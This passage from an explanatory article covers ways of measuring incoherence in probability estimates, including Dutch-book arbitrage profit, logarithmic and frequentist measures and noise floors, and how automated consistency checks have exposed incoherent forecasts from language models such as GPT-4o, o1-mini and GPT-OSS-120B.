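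Her loss depends on how the checker gets the constraint that the claims exclude each other. Suppose she also gave a credence of 0 to each of the three conjunctions, such as "American and Chinese". The checker applies the logic of "and" but takes the exclusivity only from these three zeros. An opponent sells her a ticket on each claim and buys a ticket on each conjunction from her at her price of zero. Each ticket pays 1/6 of a unit, so the six stakes add up to one unit.

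| How many of the claims are true | She pays him for tickets | He pays out on the claims | She pays out on the conjunctions | His profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3/12 | 0 | 0 | 3/12 |
| One | 3/12 | 2/12 | 0 | 1/12 |
| Two | 3/12 | 4/12 | 2/12 | 1/12 |
| Three | 3/12 | 6/12 | 6/12 | 3/12 |

He is certain to make at least 1/12 per unit staked, and no other bets would guarantee him more. But if the checker treats the exclusivity as a fact of logic, the bottom two rows are impossible and he doesn't need the tickets on the conjunctions. He can put a third of a unit on each claim, collect 1/2 and pay out at most 1/3, for a guaranteed profit of 1/6. So the score for the same mistake doubles when the exclusivity is listed as a logical relation instead of a credence, and anyone comparing scores across maps needs to know how it was listed.

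Finger gives a similar medical example. A doctor supposes that every patient with a disease has at least two of three genes, and the data show each gene in 60% of patients. The percentages for any two of the genes are consistent with this, because 60% and 60% are enough to cover every patient. But if every patient had at least two of the genes, the three percentages would add up to at least 200%, and they add up to only 180%.

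Checking triples as well would catch these cases but miss others. If four mutually exclusive claims each have a credence of 1/3, any three of them pass the check, but all four together are incoherent because they sum to 4/3. Similar examples exist for any larger number of claims. Small checks are useful because they show which credences conflict, but the linear program can show this too, since the conflicting credences are the ones the opponent bets on.

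### The arbitrage profit and the smallest repair

A Dutch book by itself gives only a yes or a no, because an opponent who doubles every bet also doubles the loss. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) deliberately uses it as a yes/no test for this reason. To get a degree of incoherence, somebody has to limit the bets. Andrews and Sarkar limit the total stake to 1 and call the largest profit that a bettor can then guarantee the *arbitrage profit*. If p_i is the credence in statement i, M_ij is 1 when that statement is true in atom j and 0 otherwise, and b_i is the stake on it (negative for a bet against), the bettor chooses stakes to make the following as large as possible:

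the smallest value, over all atoms j, of Σ b_i × (M_ij − p_i), where Σ |b_i| ≤ 1

This is another linear program. Every linear program has a partner, called its dual, with the same optimal value, and here the dual has a useful meaning. It looks for the coherent credences that require the smallest adjustment, measured by whichever number has to move furthest:

the smallest value, over all distributions, of the largest |P(statement i) − p_i|

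The treaty forecaster in the first section gave 0.60 to a treaty and 0.55 to no treaty. A bettor who sells her half a unit of each ticket wins 0.15/2 = 0.075 from her. The smallest adjustment that would make her coherent is to lower both numbers by the same 0.075, to 0.525 and 0.475.

To see why the profit can't exceed the adjustment, take any coherent set of credences and suppose its distribution is correct. The bettor's average gain on each bet is then at most his stake times the difference between the coherent credence and the stated one. His stakes add up to at most 1, so his total average gain is at most the largest of these differences. A guaranteed gain can't be larger than the average gain, so the same limit applies to it. Andrews and Sarkar use the minimax theorem from game theory to show that the best bets earn a guaranteed profit equal to the adjustment.

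In one of their examples, a model forecasting a stock gave a probability of 0.4000 to a small fall, 0.3833 to a small rise and 0.8167 to "a small fall or a small rise". The first two should add up to the third, but their sum is 0.7833, which is 0.0334 too low. Spreading the correction equally over the three numbers moves each by about 0.0111, which is the arbitrage profit.

When some credences are conditional, the largest change to a credence can exceed the profit per unit staked. For the author with credences of 0.80 in T, 0.30 in K given T and 0.40 in "T and K", the best bets stake 2.30 units for a sure gain of 0.16, a profit of about 0.070 per unit. The matching repair raises T to about 0.87 and lowers "T and K" to about 0.33, so K given T rises by about 0.08 to 0.38. This change is larger than the profit per unit because the program measures the error in P(T and K) − r × P(T), where r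 is the author's credence in K given T. That error is the change in r multiplied by P(T), which is less than 1.

The difference is much larger when the condition is improbable. If P(T) is 0.01, someone can give 0.9 to K given T and 0.004 to "T and K", which implies 0.4 for K given T. The arbitrage profit is still below 0.002. An author could therefore contradict herself badly about an unlikely scenario and still get an excellent score. A checker can find such mistakes by comparing the stated conditional credence directly with the implied one.

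Other measures add the changes together. *Measuring Inconsistency in Probabilistic Knowledge Bases* (2012) uses the smallest total change to the conditional credences, in either direction, that restores consistency. For the author above, the total is 0.16, all of it in "T and K", whereas the arbitrage profit spreads the correction over all three numbers. The calculation is harder because r is now unknown and the equation multiplies it by another unknown, P(T), so a linear program is not enough.

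### Small probabilities

The arbitrage profit is the same for a gap of ten percentage points wherever it occurs. Assigning 0.5 to a claim and 0.6 to its denial gives a profit of 0.05, and so does assigning 0.89 and 0.01. But the second pair implies chances of both 11% and 1% for the denial. If the denial describes a catastrophe, these two estimates of its risk differ by a factor of eleven.

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) wanted a measure that treats these cases differently. They treat the forecaster's credences as the opening prices of a market maker who changes the price as people trade. A trader who moves the price of a claim from p0 to p earns log p − log p0 if the claim is true and log(1 − p) − log(1 − p0) if it is false, in natural logarithms. The stakes need no cap, because the prices move until no sure profit remains.

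Let a be the credence in a claim and b the credence in its denial, so that 1 − b is a second price for the claim. The trader moves both prices to the same value p, chosen so that he earns the same whether the claim is true or false. This happens when the log-odds of p, log(p/(1 − p)), are the average of the log-odds of a and 1 − b. His guaranteed profit is then

V(a, b) = −2 log(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b))

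V(0.5, 0.6) is about 0.010, with a final price of about 0.45. V(0.89, 0.01) is about 0.057, more than five times as large. For conditional credences, Paleka and colleagues also cancel the bet if the condition is false. The resulting formula compares P(P) × P(Q|P) with the credence given to "P and Q". The author whose credences multiply to 0.24, but who answered 0.40 directly, scores about 0.030.

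Their second measure, which they call frequentist, starts from random error. Imagine a forecaster who simulates the world 400 times and reports how often an event occurs. Even with a perfect simulator, the reported frequencies would vary by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.025 for an event with probability 0.5 and about 0.005 for one with probability 0.01. A gap of given size is therefore more suspicious near 0 or 1. For a claim and its denial, the measure is

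|a + b − 1| / √(a(1 − a) + b(1 − b) + 0.001)

where the 0.001 prevents division by zero. A pair fails if the result exceeds 0.129, which is 2.58 standard deviations (a 99% confidence level) at 400 simulations.

Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, use the plain gap as their main measure and the difference in log-odds as a secondary one, after moving any probability below 0.01 up to 0.01 and any above 0.99 down to 0.99. The table applies these measures to someone who gives two different credences to the same claim. (A credence of 0.6 in the denial counts as 0.4 in the claim.)

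| Two credences in one claim | Arbitrage profit | Logarithmic measure (fails from 0.01) | Frequentist measure (fails above 0.129) | Difference in log-odds, with limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.40 | 0.050 | 0.010, fails | 0.143, fails | 0.41 |
| 0.11 and 0.01 | 0.050 | 0.057, fails | 0.303, fails | 2.50 |
| 0.54 and 0.50 | 0.020 | 0.002, passes | 0.057, passes | 0.16 |
| 0.05 and 0.01 | 0.020 | 0.016, fails | 0.166, fails | 1.65 |
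| 0.01 and 0.001 | 0.0045 | 0.005, passes | 0.083, passes | 0 |

The last row is worrying for anyone who checks estimates of extinction risk, because a tenfold disagreement between 1% and 0.1% could easily change a policy, yet it passes both of the tests that Paleka and colleagues designed to be sensitive near zero. The log-odds difference is zero because the limit turns 0.001 into 0.01. Without the limit, it would be 2.31. The frequentist measure can't reliably separate the two estimates because 400 simulations would contain only about four occurrences of a 1% event and usually none of a 0.1% event. With 4,000 simulations, the cut-off would drop to about 0.041 and the pair would fail, but so would 0.54 and 0.50. For very small risks, reporting the ratio between the two numbers is probably better than relying on a general-purpose threshold.

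### Thresholds and noise floors

Almost nobody's credences are exactly coherent, so a checker needs a threshold below which it ignores incoherence. Paleka and colleagues set the threshold for the logarithmic measure at 0.01 to match a forecaster who gives the Republican and Democratic parties a combined 110% chance of winning a presidential election. They then chose settings for the frequentist measure that make it about equally strict. They point out that an election model might give a candidate 48% on one run and 50% on another, which is no reason to discard it.

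Rounding sets a more objective minimum. Andrews and Sarkar asked for four decimal places, so rounding can move an answer by at most 0.00005. Since the arbitrage profit is the smallest adjustment that restores coherence, rounding alone can't produce a profit above 0.00005. Likewise, if a human author rounds to whole percentages, a profit of up to 0.005 may come from rounding alone, and if she rounds to the nearest 5%, the limit is 0.025. The treaty forecaster's 0.075 is too large to come from either kind of rounding.

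Models also give different answers to identical questions, and Li and colleagues estimate how much incoherence this would cause by itself. They ask for the credence in a statement (s) and in its denial (n) twice, and for each pair calculate

|(s₁ − s₂) + (n₁ − n₂)| / √2

The average is their *noise floor*, an estimate of how far s + n would typically be from 1 if random variation were the only cause. Subtracting one run from the other cancels any systematic error but combines the noise of both runs, which increases its typical size by a factor of √2, so they divide by √2. This correction is exact for independent noise with a normal distribution and approximate otherwise. Suppose a model answers 0.62 and 0.43 on the first run and 0.60 and 0.44 on the second. The sums are 1.05 and 1.04, so the violations are 0.05 and 0.04, but the noise estimate is 0.01/√2, or about 0.007. Most of this model's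 incoherence would remain however many times the questions were repeated. For Jev, a model that returns probabilities instead of text, Li and colleagues found violations about five times the noise floor.

They also warn that confident forecasters can look coherent merely because their answers are near 0 or 1, which leaves little room for a gap. To control for this, they compare two systems on questions to which both gave similar probabilities. An analyst who compares an AI optimist with a pessimist has the same problem, because if the optimist's credences in disaster are all below 2%, no two of them can differ by ten percentage points.

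### Counting faults and weighing them

The arbitrage profit depends on the worst conflict, so it may not reflect the others. If two groups of statements have no logical connection, the profit for both together is the larger of the two separate profits, as Andrews and Sarkar note for forecasts about two stocks. Adding statements never lowers the profit, because the bettor can ignore the new tickets, but the profit may stay the same even if the new credences are full of mistakes.

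A measure that adds up squared changes can therefore rank two maps in the opposite order from the arbitrage profit. One map has a single conflict, the treaty forecaster's 0.60 and 0.55. Another has five unrelated claims, each with a credence of 0.60 and a credence of 0.50 in its denial. The arbitrage profit is 0.075 for the first map and 0.050 for the second, but the smallest total of squared changes is about 0.011 for the first and 0.025 for the second. Paleka and colleagues add profits across questions, so their measure also counts every conflict. The largest change is the natural measure for finding the worst error in a map, while a total is better for judging how carefully the author chose her numbers.

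Philosophers and statisticians worked on such measures long before language models. *Two Measures of Incoherence* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 1998) divides the sure loss by the money that one side must set aside to cover the bets. Their *How Sets of Coherent Probabilities May Serve as Models* (1999) applies this to three claims, exactly one of which is true, with a credence of 0.5 in each. An opponent who sells a $1 ticket on each claim collects $1.50 and pays out $1. He could lose 50 cents on each ticket, so he sets aside $1.50, and his rate of profit is 1/3. With credences of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2, he does best by selling tickets on only the first two claims. He is then guaranteed 30 cents on the 70 cents he sets aside, a rate of 3/7, compared with 1/3 if he sells all three.

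The same paper has a result that is useful for extending an incoherent map. Suppose someone's credences in three exclusive and exhaustive cases are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2, which add up to only 0.8, and she must now state a credence in the second case given that the first is false. The ordinary ratio, 0.3/(0.3 + 0.2) = 0.6, never increases the opponent's rate of profit, so by this measure it leaves her map no more incoherent than before.

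De Bona and Finger (2015), in *Measuring inconsistency in probabilistic logic*, show that no measure can meet three reasonable requirements at once. The score should be zero exactly when the credences are consistent, it should change smoothly as they change, and it should not depend on any number that plays no part in a smallest conflicting set. Suppose the claims that the first developer is "American" and "Chinese" have credences of 0.50 each, and "European" has 0.10. All three numbers are needed to produce the conflict, which has an excess of 0.10. If "American" rises to 0.51, it conflicts with "Chinese" even without "European", so under the last requirement the score must ignore "European" and count an excess of only 0.01. A smaller increase would bring the score even closer to zero, so the score would have to jump as soon as "American" rose above 0.50. The arbitrage profit avoids this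 jump by giving up the last requirement. A checker that reports only the smallest conflicts would flag "American" and "Chinese", then find a new conflict with "European" once the author had fixed them.

De Bona and Staffel (2017), in *Graded Incoherence for Accuracy-Firsters*, use accuracy to explain why a smaller score is better even if the credences remain incoherent. They measure incoherence by the distance to the nearest coherent credences, using a distance derived from a rule for scoring accuracy, such as the Brier score. Moving straight towards those credences, even part of the way, then improves accuracy whatever turns out true. If the treaty forecaster goes halfway, from 0.60 and 0.55 to 0.5625 and 0.5125, her Brier score falls from 0.231 to 0.227 if there is a treaty and from 0.281 to 0.277 if there isn't. Other ways of becoming less incoherent don't guarantee an improvement, as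 the first section's comparison of 0.95 and 0.10 with 0.50 and 0.50 shows.

*Degrees of incoherence, Dutch bookability & guidance value* (2022) argues that the size of a possible Dutch book is a poor measure of how well credences guide practical decisions, and recommends strictly proper scoring rules instead. Under such a rule, a person expects the best score if she reports her actual credence. The Brier score is one example, and the logarithmic score behind V is another. V is the improvement in total logarithmic score that the forecaster could have guaranteed by giving coherent answers, so it is meaningful even for someone who would never bet.

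## How language-model forecasters are checked automatically

The statements in an argument map are already linked, but a researcher who audits a language model has to create linked statements. She needs hundreds or thousands of them to estimate the failure rate reliably, so she usually has another language model write them.

Testing the model on past questions with known answers would be simpler, but Paleka et al. (2026) warn in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that such tests suffer from temporal leakage, in which information from after the forecast date reaches the model. These tests also can't check forecasts about 2040, because the answers aren't known yet.

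### Finding mistakes without knowing the answers

In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) asked how people could find mistakes in a model that is better at a task than they are. They give the model several inputs whose correct answers must be related in a known way, and look for cases where its answers violate that relation. As with the treaty forecaster, any such case proves that at least one answer is wrong.

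Fluri and colleagues began with chess, where machines already play far better than people. Rotating or mirroring the board doesn't change who is winning if there are no pawns and neither side can castle. They generated 200,000 such positions and gave each one in several orientations to Leela Chess Zero, an engine that scores positions from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). Its scores for the same position differed by more than 0.25 in 0.6% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%, or about 180 positions. Letting the engine examine eight times as many positions before scoring each one reduced the failures only by a factor of 3 to 6.6. A deliberate search for bad positions found up to nine times as many large failures as random sampling did, so a low failure rate on random checks can be misleading.

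Researchers asked GPT-3.5 Turbo to decide whether suspects should get bail. For 78 of 1,560 suspects, the model refused bail based on the original criminal record but granted it when the researchers made the record worse.

To test forecasting, Fluri and colleagues wrote or collected 380 sets of questions and posed them to GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. The table shows the share of sets each model failed badly.

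| Check | Sets | What counts as a bad failure | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An event and its negation | 175 | The sum is more than 0.2 away from 1 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewordings of one question | 104 | Two answers differ by more than 0.2 | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| A quantity that can only rise, or only fall, over five dates | 50 | The forecasts' rank correlation with the expected order is below 0.6 | 42.0% | 16.0% |
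| Bayes' rule: P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A) | 51 | The two products differ by more than 0.04 | 68.6% | 58.8% |

Both products in the last row calculate the probability of "A and B". Fluri and colleagues scored this check by the square root of the gap between the products, so the threshold of 0.2 that they used across checks corresponds to a gap of only 0.04 here. This stricter threshold probably explains some of the high failure rate, although a smaller threshold is reasonable for products, which are smaller than the probabilities being multiplied. The threshold doesn't explain why GPT-4 improved so much less on this check than on the others.

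Random variation explains only a small part of the failures. When the researchers repeated the reworded-question test with identical wording, they found less than a fifth as many bad failures. They also told GPT-4 to work out the opposite question and then answer both together. Its failure rate fell from 10.9% to 2.9% on negation but rose from 12.5% to 17.3% on rewordings, and it did no better on Bayes' rule. Passing one check after special instructions is therefore poor evidence that a model will pass the others.

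### How the pipeline builds a check

Fluri and colleagues checked many of their questions by hand. Paleka and colleagues automated nearly all of the process in 2024, so a single program could write the questions, put them to a forecaster and score the answers.

The program starts from ordinary forecasting questions, each with a title, a date and a paragraph defining what counts as a yes. Paleka and colleagues took 242 of these from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, and another 1,000 came from news articles. The answers to news-based questions tend to be yes because newspapers mostly report things that happened. A language model therefore also wrote variants with a different company or place. For example, it turned a question about Tesla upgrading its cars' software in China into one about Ford in the United States.

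GPT-4o then writes the related questions. In one published example, the base questions are whether the United States will pass a federal law on the ethical use of AI in energy management before 2028 and whether Canada will implement a nationwide AI policy before then. GPT-4o produced a third question from these, whether both will happen. Most pairs of base questions are unrelated, such as one about SpaceX's value and one about Sri Lanka's rice production, and few people have a considered view on what one implies about the other. The program therefore asks a model to score 2,000 possible combinations for relevance and keeps only the best.

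Next, another call to GPT-4o checks whether to reject the new questions. For pairs in which one event should entail another, the instructions include an example that should be rejected. The first question is whether at least half of the world's population will live in Asia by 2050, and the second is whether Asia will have at least 3 billion residents. The first doesn't entail the second, because the world's population could fall below 6 billion. This is easy to miss because half of today's population is about 4 billion.

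The forecaster receives the surviving questions one at a time, without access to the others or to its earlier answers. Otherwise, it could answer a question's negation by subtracting its first answer from 1. In some runs it returns only a number, while in others it reasons in writing first and a second model extracts the probability. The program then scores each set of answers with the logarithmic and frequentist measures from the previous section.

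### The ten checks

In the table below, A is "the United States passes a federal AI law before 2028", B is "Canada adopts a national AI policy before 2028" and C is "the two countries sign an AI treaty before 2028". The rules come from Paleka and colleagues, and the numbers are invented.

| Check | Rule | Credences that break it |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | A 0.40, not A 0.70 |
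| Paraphrase | P(A) = P(A in other words) | A 0.40, "Congress enacts an AI law by the end of 2027" 0.55 |
| Consequence | If A entails B, P(A) ≤ P(B) | A law before July 2027 0.45, a law before 2028 0.35 |
| AndOr | P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | A 0.40, B 0.50, either 0.60, both 0.15 |
| And | P(A and B) is at least P(A) + P(B) − 1 and at most the smaller of P(A) and P(B) | A 0.40, B 0.50, both 0.55 |
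| Or | P(A or B) is at least the larger of P(A) and P(B) and at most their sum | A 0.40, B 0.50, either 0.35 |
| But | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B and not A) | A 0.40, B without A 0.30, either 0.55 |
| Cond | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | A 0.40, B given A 0.50, both 0.35 |
| CondCond | P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) = P(A and B and C) | 0.40, 0.50 and 0.50, all three 0.25 |
| ExpEvidence | P(A) = P(A given B) × P(B) + P(A given not B) × P(not B) | A 0.40, B 0.50, A given B 0.70, A given not B 0.40 |

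Several of these checks match links in an argument map. The Consequence check tests a link in which one statement entails another. The And check tests two premises that are jointly needed for a conclusion, and its lower limit is Adams's bound. The ExpEvidence check applies the law of total probability, so it tests links from evidence for or against a statement.

Cond and CondCond test chains such as T, K and M in the first section. The author who gave 0.40 to "T and K" fails Cond, and CondCond would multiply the probabilities along the whole chain and compare the product with her direct estimate for all three. The But check applies to a conclusion that can happen in two ways, such as the disaster on that map. Negation and Paraphrase test the wording of a single statement, so they are useful for any map but do not test its links.

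Some checks are much easier to pass than others. A program that answers 50% to every question passes seven of them and fails only But, Cond and CondCond. It fails Cond because its 50% answers for "A" and for "B given A" imply 25% for "A and B", but it answers 50%. An auditor who used only the simplest checks could give this useless forecaster a perfect score. Failures on Cond and CondCond were also among the best predictors of inaccurate forecasts.

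### What the checks found

Paleka and colleagues ran most of their forecasters on 5,000 sets of questions. Each of the ten checks had 200 sets from the forecasting sites and 300 from the news. The table shows how often two models from 2024 failed by the logarithmic measure. The last column comes from a separate collection of questions about events up to 2028.

| Check | o1-mini, forecasting sites | o1-mini, news | GPT-4o, events up to 2028 |
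|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 58% | 52% | 49% |
| Paraphrase | 56% | 53% | 37% |
| Consequence | 27% | 18% | 7% |
| AndOr | 65% | 57% | 46% |
| And | 24% | 23% | 23% |
| Or | 48% | 48% | 36% |
| But | 60% | 63% | 58% |
| Cond | 41% | 66% | 66% |
| CondCond | 30% | 54% | 65% |
| ExpEvidence | 47% | 45% | 35% |

o1-mini was one of OpenAI's early reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer. More than half of the time, rewording a question changed its answer by more than the tolerance, which is about ten percentage points for probabilities near 50%.

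The failure rates are lower for Consequence and And, but those checks only require an inequality, which many wrong answers satisfy. Two numbers chosen at random would fail the Consequence check about half the time, so o1-mini's 27% failure rate is not very good, while GPT-4o's 7% is much better.

The 2028 collection has 900 base questions and 3,000 sets, 300 for each check. The questions include whether Australia's economy will grow by at least 3% a year for three consecutive years, and whether Switzerland will hold a referendum on joining the European Union. GPT-4o wrote them as if the date were 1 October 2024, so there were no outcomes for a model to memorise. A developer could still train a model to answer these questions consistently, and Paleka and colleagues suggest keeping some of them secret in a future version.

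This is closer to estimating AI risk, where there are also no outcomes to check against. But questions about GDP and referendums have precise criteria and a horizon of about three years. A model that handles them well might do worse on the question of whether AI systems will take control of the world this century.

### Newer models

o1-mini and GPT-4o are now very old models, but more recent ones have not eliminated the problem. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, tested GPT-5.1 with access to a news search. Their 1,587 test questions came from ForecastBench, a public forecasting benchmark, and dated from May to July 2026. For each question, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a negation, a set of alternatives of which exactly one must happen, and a series of increasingly general events.

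The mean squared error for negations was 0.047, which has a square root of about 0.22. The probabilities of a question and its negation therefore typically added up to something like 78% or 122%, although a few very large errors could produce the same average. For the sets of alternatives, the mean squared error was 0.22, which corresponds to a total about 47 percentage points away from 100%. Each of these sets has at least three members, so more errors add up. Violations were much smaller for the series of increasingly general events, averaging about 0.019, but these only have to satisfy inequalities. Kotawala (2026) tested a panel of four mid-range models and found some incoherence in 33% to 94% of groups of related questions, but that count includes groups with only a tiny discrepancy.

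To measure the direction of the errors, Cho and Koshiyama (2026, *OptimismBench*) asked 16 models for the probability of a good outcome in each of 60 short scenarios and, separately, for the probability of its opposite. The two answers added up to about 110% on average for GPT-5.4 and about 95% for Claude Opus 4.6. On a control set of scenarios that stated the probability, every model repeated it correctly, so the errors appeared only when a model had to form its own estimate.

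Cho and Koshiyama call a model optimistic if its totals exceed 100% and pessimistic if they fall short, but the totals alone don't justify those words. A model that gives 70% to success and 40% to failure has the same 110% total as one that gives 40% to success and 70% to failure, and it would be strange to call both optimistic. Finding out whether a model leans towards good or bad outcomes requires some other standard to compare at least one of the two answers against.

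Cho and Koshiyama also gave five models from Anthropic, Google and Mistral two sets of tests. In 50 conjunction tests, the models gave "A and B" a higher probability than A in only 0% to 10% of cases. The other 96 tests, which they call dose-response tests, present increasingly strong evidence in one direction. For example, a model might estimate a company's chance of success if its founder has two, five or ten years of experience. The estimates should keep moving the same way, but they reversed in 27% to 47% of cases.

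Cho and Koshiyama group both kinds of test as tests of the probability axioms, but a reversal doesn't break any axiom, as the earlier example of the alignment tests showed. Someone can coherently believe that founders with ten years of experience do worse than founders with five. A small reversal may also be random variation. The result still matters to anyone who asks a model to fill in an argument map, because most links in a map of AI risk represent one thing making another more likely, and a model can get the direction of those links wrong while satisfying every axiom.

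### When the question is at fault

All these failure rates assume that the related questions really are related in the way the checker thinks. If they aren't, a sound forecaster can look incoherent. Cho and Koshiyama introduce their work with a model that gives a startup a 70% chance of success and a 15% chance of failure, and they treat the missing 15 points as a distortion. But a startup can also survive for years without doing either, in which case the two answers may be perfectly coherent. (They avoid this problem in scenarios with wording such as "passes the exam" and "does not pass the exam".)

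Dates cause similar trouble. In one example question from Paleka and colleagues, the title refers to SpaceX landing people on Mars before 2030, but the detailed criteria count any landing up to the end of 2030. Suppose a forecaster gives 4% to a landing before 2030 and 10% to a landing by the end of 2030. She reads the criteria and answers 10%. If a model wrote the negation from the title alone, she would give it 96%, consistent with her 4%. Her two answers add up to 106%, and the logarithmic measure is about 0.015, which counts as a failure. She has made no mistake, because a landing during 2030 would make both statements true.

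The program can also copy a fault from one question to another. A published question about India's winter harvest first describes success as matching the five-year average and then defines it as beating the average by 5%. When the model adapted the question to Pakistan, it kept the contradiction.

The verifier should catch such errors, but it has weaknesses too. Under its instructions for Consequence, it must reject any pair that needs an extra assumption. But the first example of a valid pair in those instructions is that a computer able to receive emails must be connected to the internet, which is false for a computer on a closed office network. GPT-4o both writes and verifies the questions, which probably makes the verifier less reliable, since the model may misread a question the same way twice.

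Bad questions are unlikely to explain most of the failures, however. If a paraphrase changes the meaning of a question, most forecasters should tend to fail the check. On the news questions, GPT-4o-mini failed 27% of the paraphrase checks and o1-mini failed 53%. Even if bad paraphrases caused every failure by GPT-4o-mini, about half of o1-mini's failures would need another explanation. This argument is rough, because a forecaster can pass a faulty check by luck.

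Andrews and Sarkar provide better evidence. They asked models about ranges of stock returns, where arithmetic determines how the answers should relate, so a question-writing model's misreading can't affect the results. They still found incoherence in all 15 models they tested. The average arbitrage profit ranged from about 0.002 for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. A profit of 0.199 means that, on average, at least one of the model's 14 answers would have to move by about 20 percentage points to make the set coherent.

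Fluri and colleagues write that a conflict between forecasts may also not be a mistake when a forecast affects the outcome. If everyone trusts a forecaster, publishing a 90% chance that a bank will fail could cause a run and prove correct, while publishing a 5% chance could keep customers calm and also prove correct. Two copies of the forecaster, asked separately, might therefore give different answers. Estimates of AI risk could also affect the outcome if governments or companies act on them.

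For some statements about AI risk, a checker can build the logical relations into the questions, as Andrews and Sarkar do. A catastrophe by 2040 is also a catastrophe by 2100, and an event that kills half of humanity also kills a tenth of it, so no model has to judge whether one implies the other. The relations are harder to establish for statements with words like "misaligned" and "in control". Someone who gives 10% to "AI systems take control of the world" and 70% to "humans stay in control" may be allowing for a future in which they share control, so the two probabilities need not add up to 100%. Fluri and colleagues expect that people or trustworthy models will have to examine the reported failures when the relations are not certain, which seems unavoidable for statements like these.

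## How the way of asking changes the result

Arithmetic links the questions about stock returns, so a researcher can keep the questions the same and change only how she asks them. The incoherence she measures varies so much with the way of asking that each score applies only to a model asked in a particular way.

### Fourteen questions about one day

Andrews and Sarkar chose 100 cases, each a single stock on one trading day between August and December 2025. They showed a model the stock's previous 60 daily returns, scaled to have a standard deviation of 1, without the company's name. They divided the possible returns for the next day into four ranges: below −1, between −1 and 0, between 0 and 1, and 1 or above. They wrote one question for each of the 14 ways to choose some but not all of these ranges, and asked each question in a new session with no access to the others.

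Most of their experiments used GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI that came out before the first of these days. It was also the most coherent of the 15 models. Its average arbitrage profit was 0.0021, about a hundredth of Mistral Small 3.2's 0.199, and its profit reached 0.001 in 48 of the 100 cases and 0.01 in six.

The earlier example, in which 0.4000 and 0.3833 should have added up to 0.8167, comes from an unusually bad set of answers, with a profit of about 0.011.

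Incoherence grew when the questions had more logical connections. For pairs of stocks, Andrews and Sarkar added 16 questions about both at once, such as whether both would fall sharply. This raised the average profit by 0.0024, more than the whole profit in the basic test. Because extra questions can never lower the profit, Andrews and Sarkar also compared sets of equal size. Profits were about 0.001 higher in "linked" sets, where four of the joint events added up to one of the single-stock events, than in "dispersed" sets, where they didn't. The difference was about 0.002 when the joint events connected two days instead of two stocks.

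The model answered each question without seeing the others, so the links between questions can't have caused its answers to disagree. The richer sets of questions revealed disagreements that were already there. For the same reason, if one model fills in two argument maps equally carefully, the map with more redundant links will probably get the worse score.

Andrews and Sarkar also moved the target day two, five or ten years into the future, so nobody can yet score these forecasts. The average profit was between 0.007 and 0.008, more than three times the average for next-day forecasts. The longer time span may not be the only cause, since they also told the model to assume in these questions that the stock would still be trading.

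### Headlines, moods and repeated questions

The table shows the results of asking about the same 14 next-day events in different ways. All of these results are for GPT-OSS-120B, and other models might react differently.

| What changed | Effect on the arbitrage profit |
|---|---|
| The prompt gave the share of the 60 past returns in each range | Lower |
| The prompt told the model to count those shares itself and start from them | Much higher |
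| The prompt named the company | Slightly higher |
| The prompt named the company and quoted a news headline about it | Much higher |
| One query asked about an event and its denial | Lower |
| One query asked about two events with a weaker logical relation | Higher |
| One query asked about all 14 events | Almost zero |
| The researchers averaged the answers from up to five runs | Slightly lower |
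| The prompt included an irrelevant note from the user | Higher for most notes, by up to about ten times |

Oddly, giving the model the counts helped, but telling it to count for itself hurt. Perhaps it miscounts slightly differently in each session, so that its answers start from different figures.

The two most harmful notes were an expression of optimism about the stock and a remark that the user's "gut says the probability is around 70%". Even "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way" and a mention of having had coffee increased incoherence. A simple explanation for the effect of the 70% notes is that the model moves every answer towards 70%. Suppose it would have given 0.30 to an event happening and 0.70 to it not happening, and the note moves each answer a tenth of the way to 0.70. The first becomes 0.34 and the second stays at 0.70, so they add up to 1.04 instead of 1.

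Andrews and Sarkar acknowledge that the user's optimism could be weak evidence that the stock will rise. But a model that took it as evidence should have lowered its probability of a fall by as much as it raised its probability of a rise, which would have changed the forecast without making it incoherent.

Averaging several runs did little because 95% of the answers were identical in all five runs. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) found that the value of repetition depends on the model. He gave seven newer models short sets of records, such as the track records of several news sources, and asked for the probability of an event. In separate calls, he asked for the numbers needed to calculate the same probability by the law of total probability. He also worded some of the questions three ways.

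On a single wording, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 looked equally incoherent, with an average gap of 0.26 in log-odds, or about six percentage points near 50%. Most of GLM's gaps changed with the wording, so averaging across wordings would remove much of its incoherence. Gemini's gaps varied as much, but many varied around a value other than zero, and asking again would not fix those.

### One conversation or many

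Almost all the incoherence disappeared when one query asked about all 14 events, which suggests that a model's answers are more consistent when it gives them together. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal) tested this with ordinary forecasting questions. It used 30 scenarios, ten for each of three rules: the probabilities that an event will and won't happen must add up to 100%, two wordings of the same question must get the same answer, and a probability must not rise as its condition becomes harder to meet. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 2.5 32B answered the questions first in separate chats and then in one continuous dialogue.

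In separate chats, the models broke the rules in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. Gemini gave a 35% probability to a Chinese blockade or quarantine of Taiwan before September 2026 and 88% to neither happening. It also gave a higher probability to Russia controlling at least 75% of Donbas (80%) than to it controlling at least 70% (60%). In a single dialogue, Gemini's failure rate fell to 10%, and Gemma failed in only one of the 30 scenarios.

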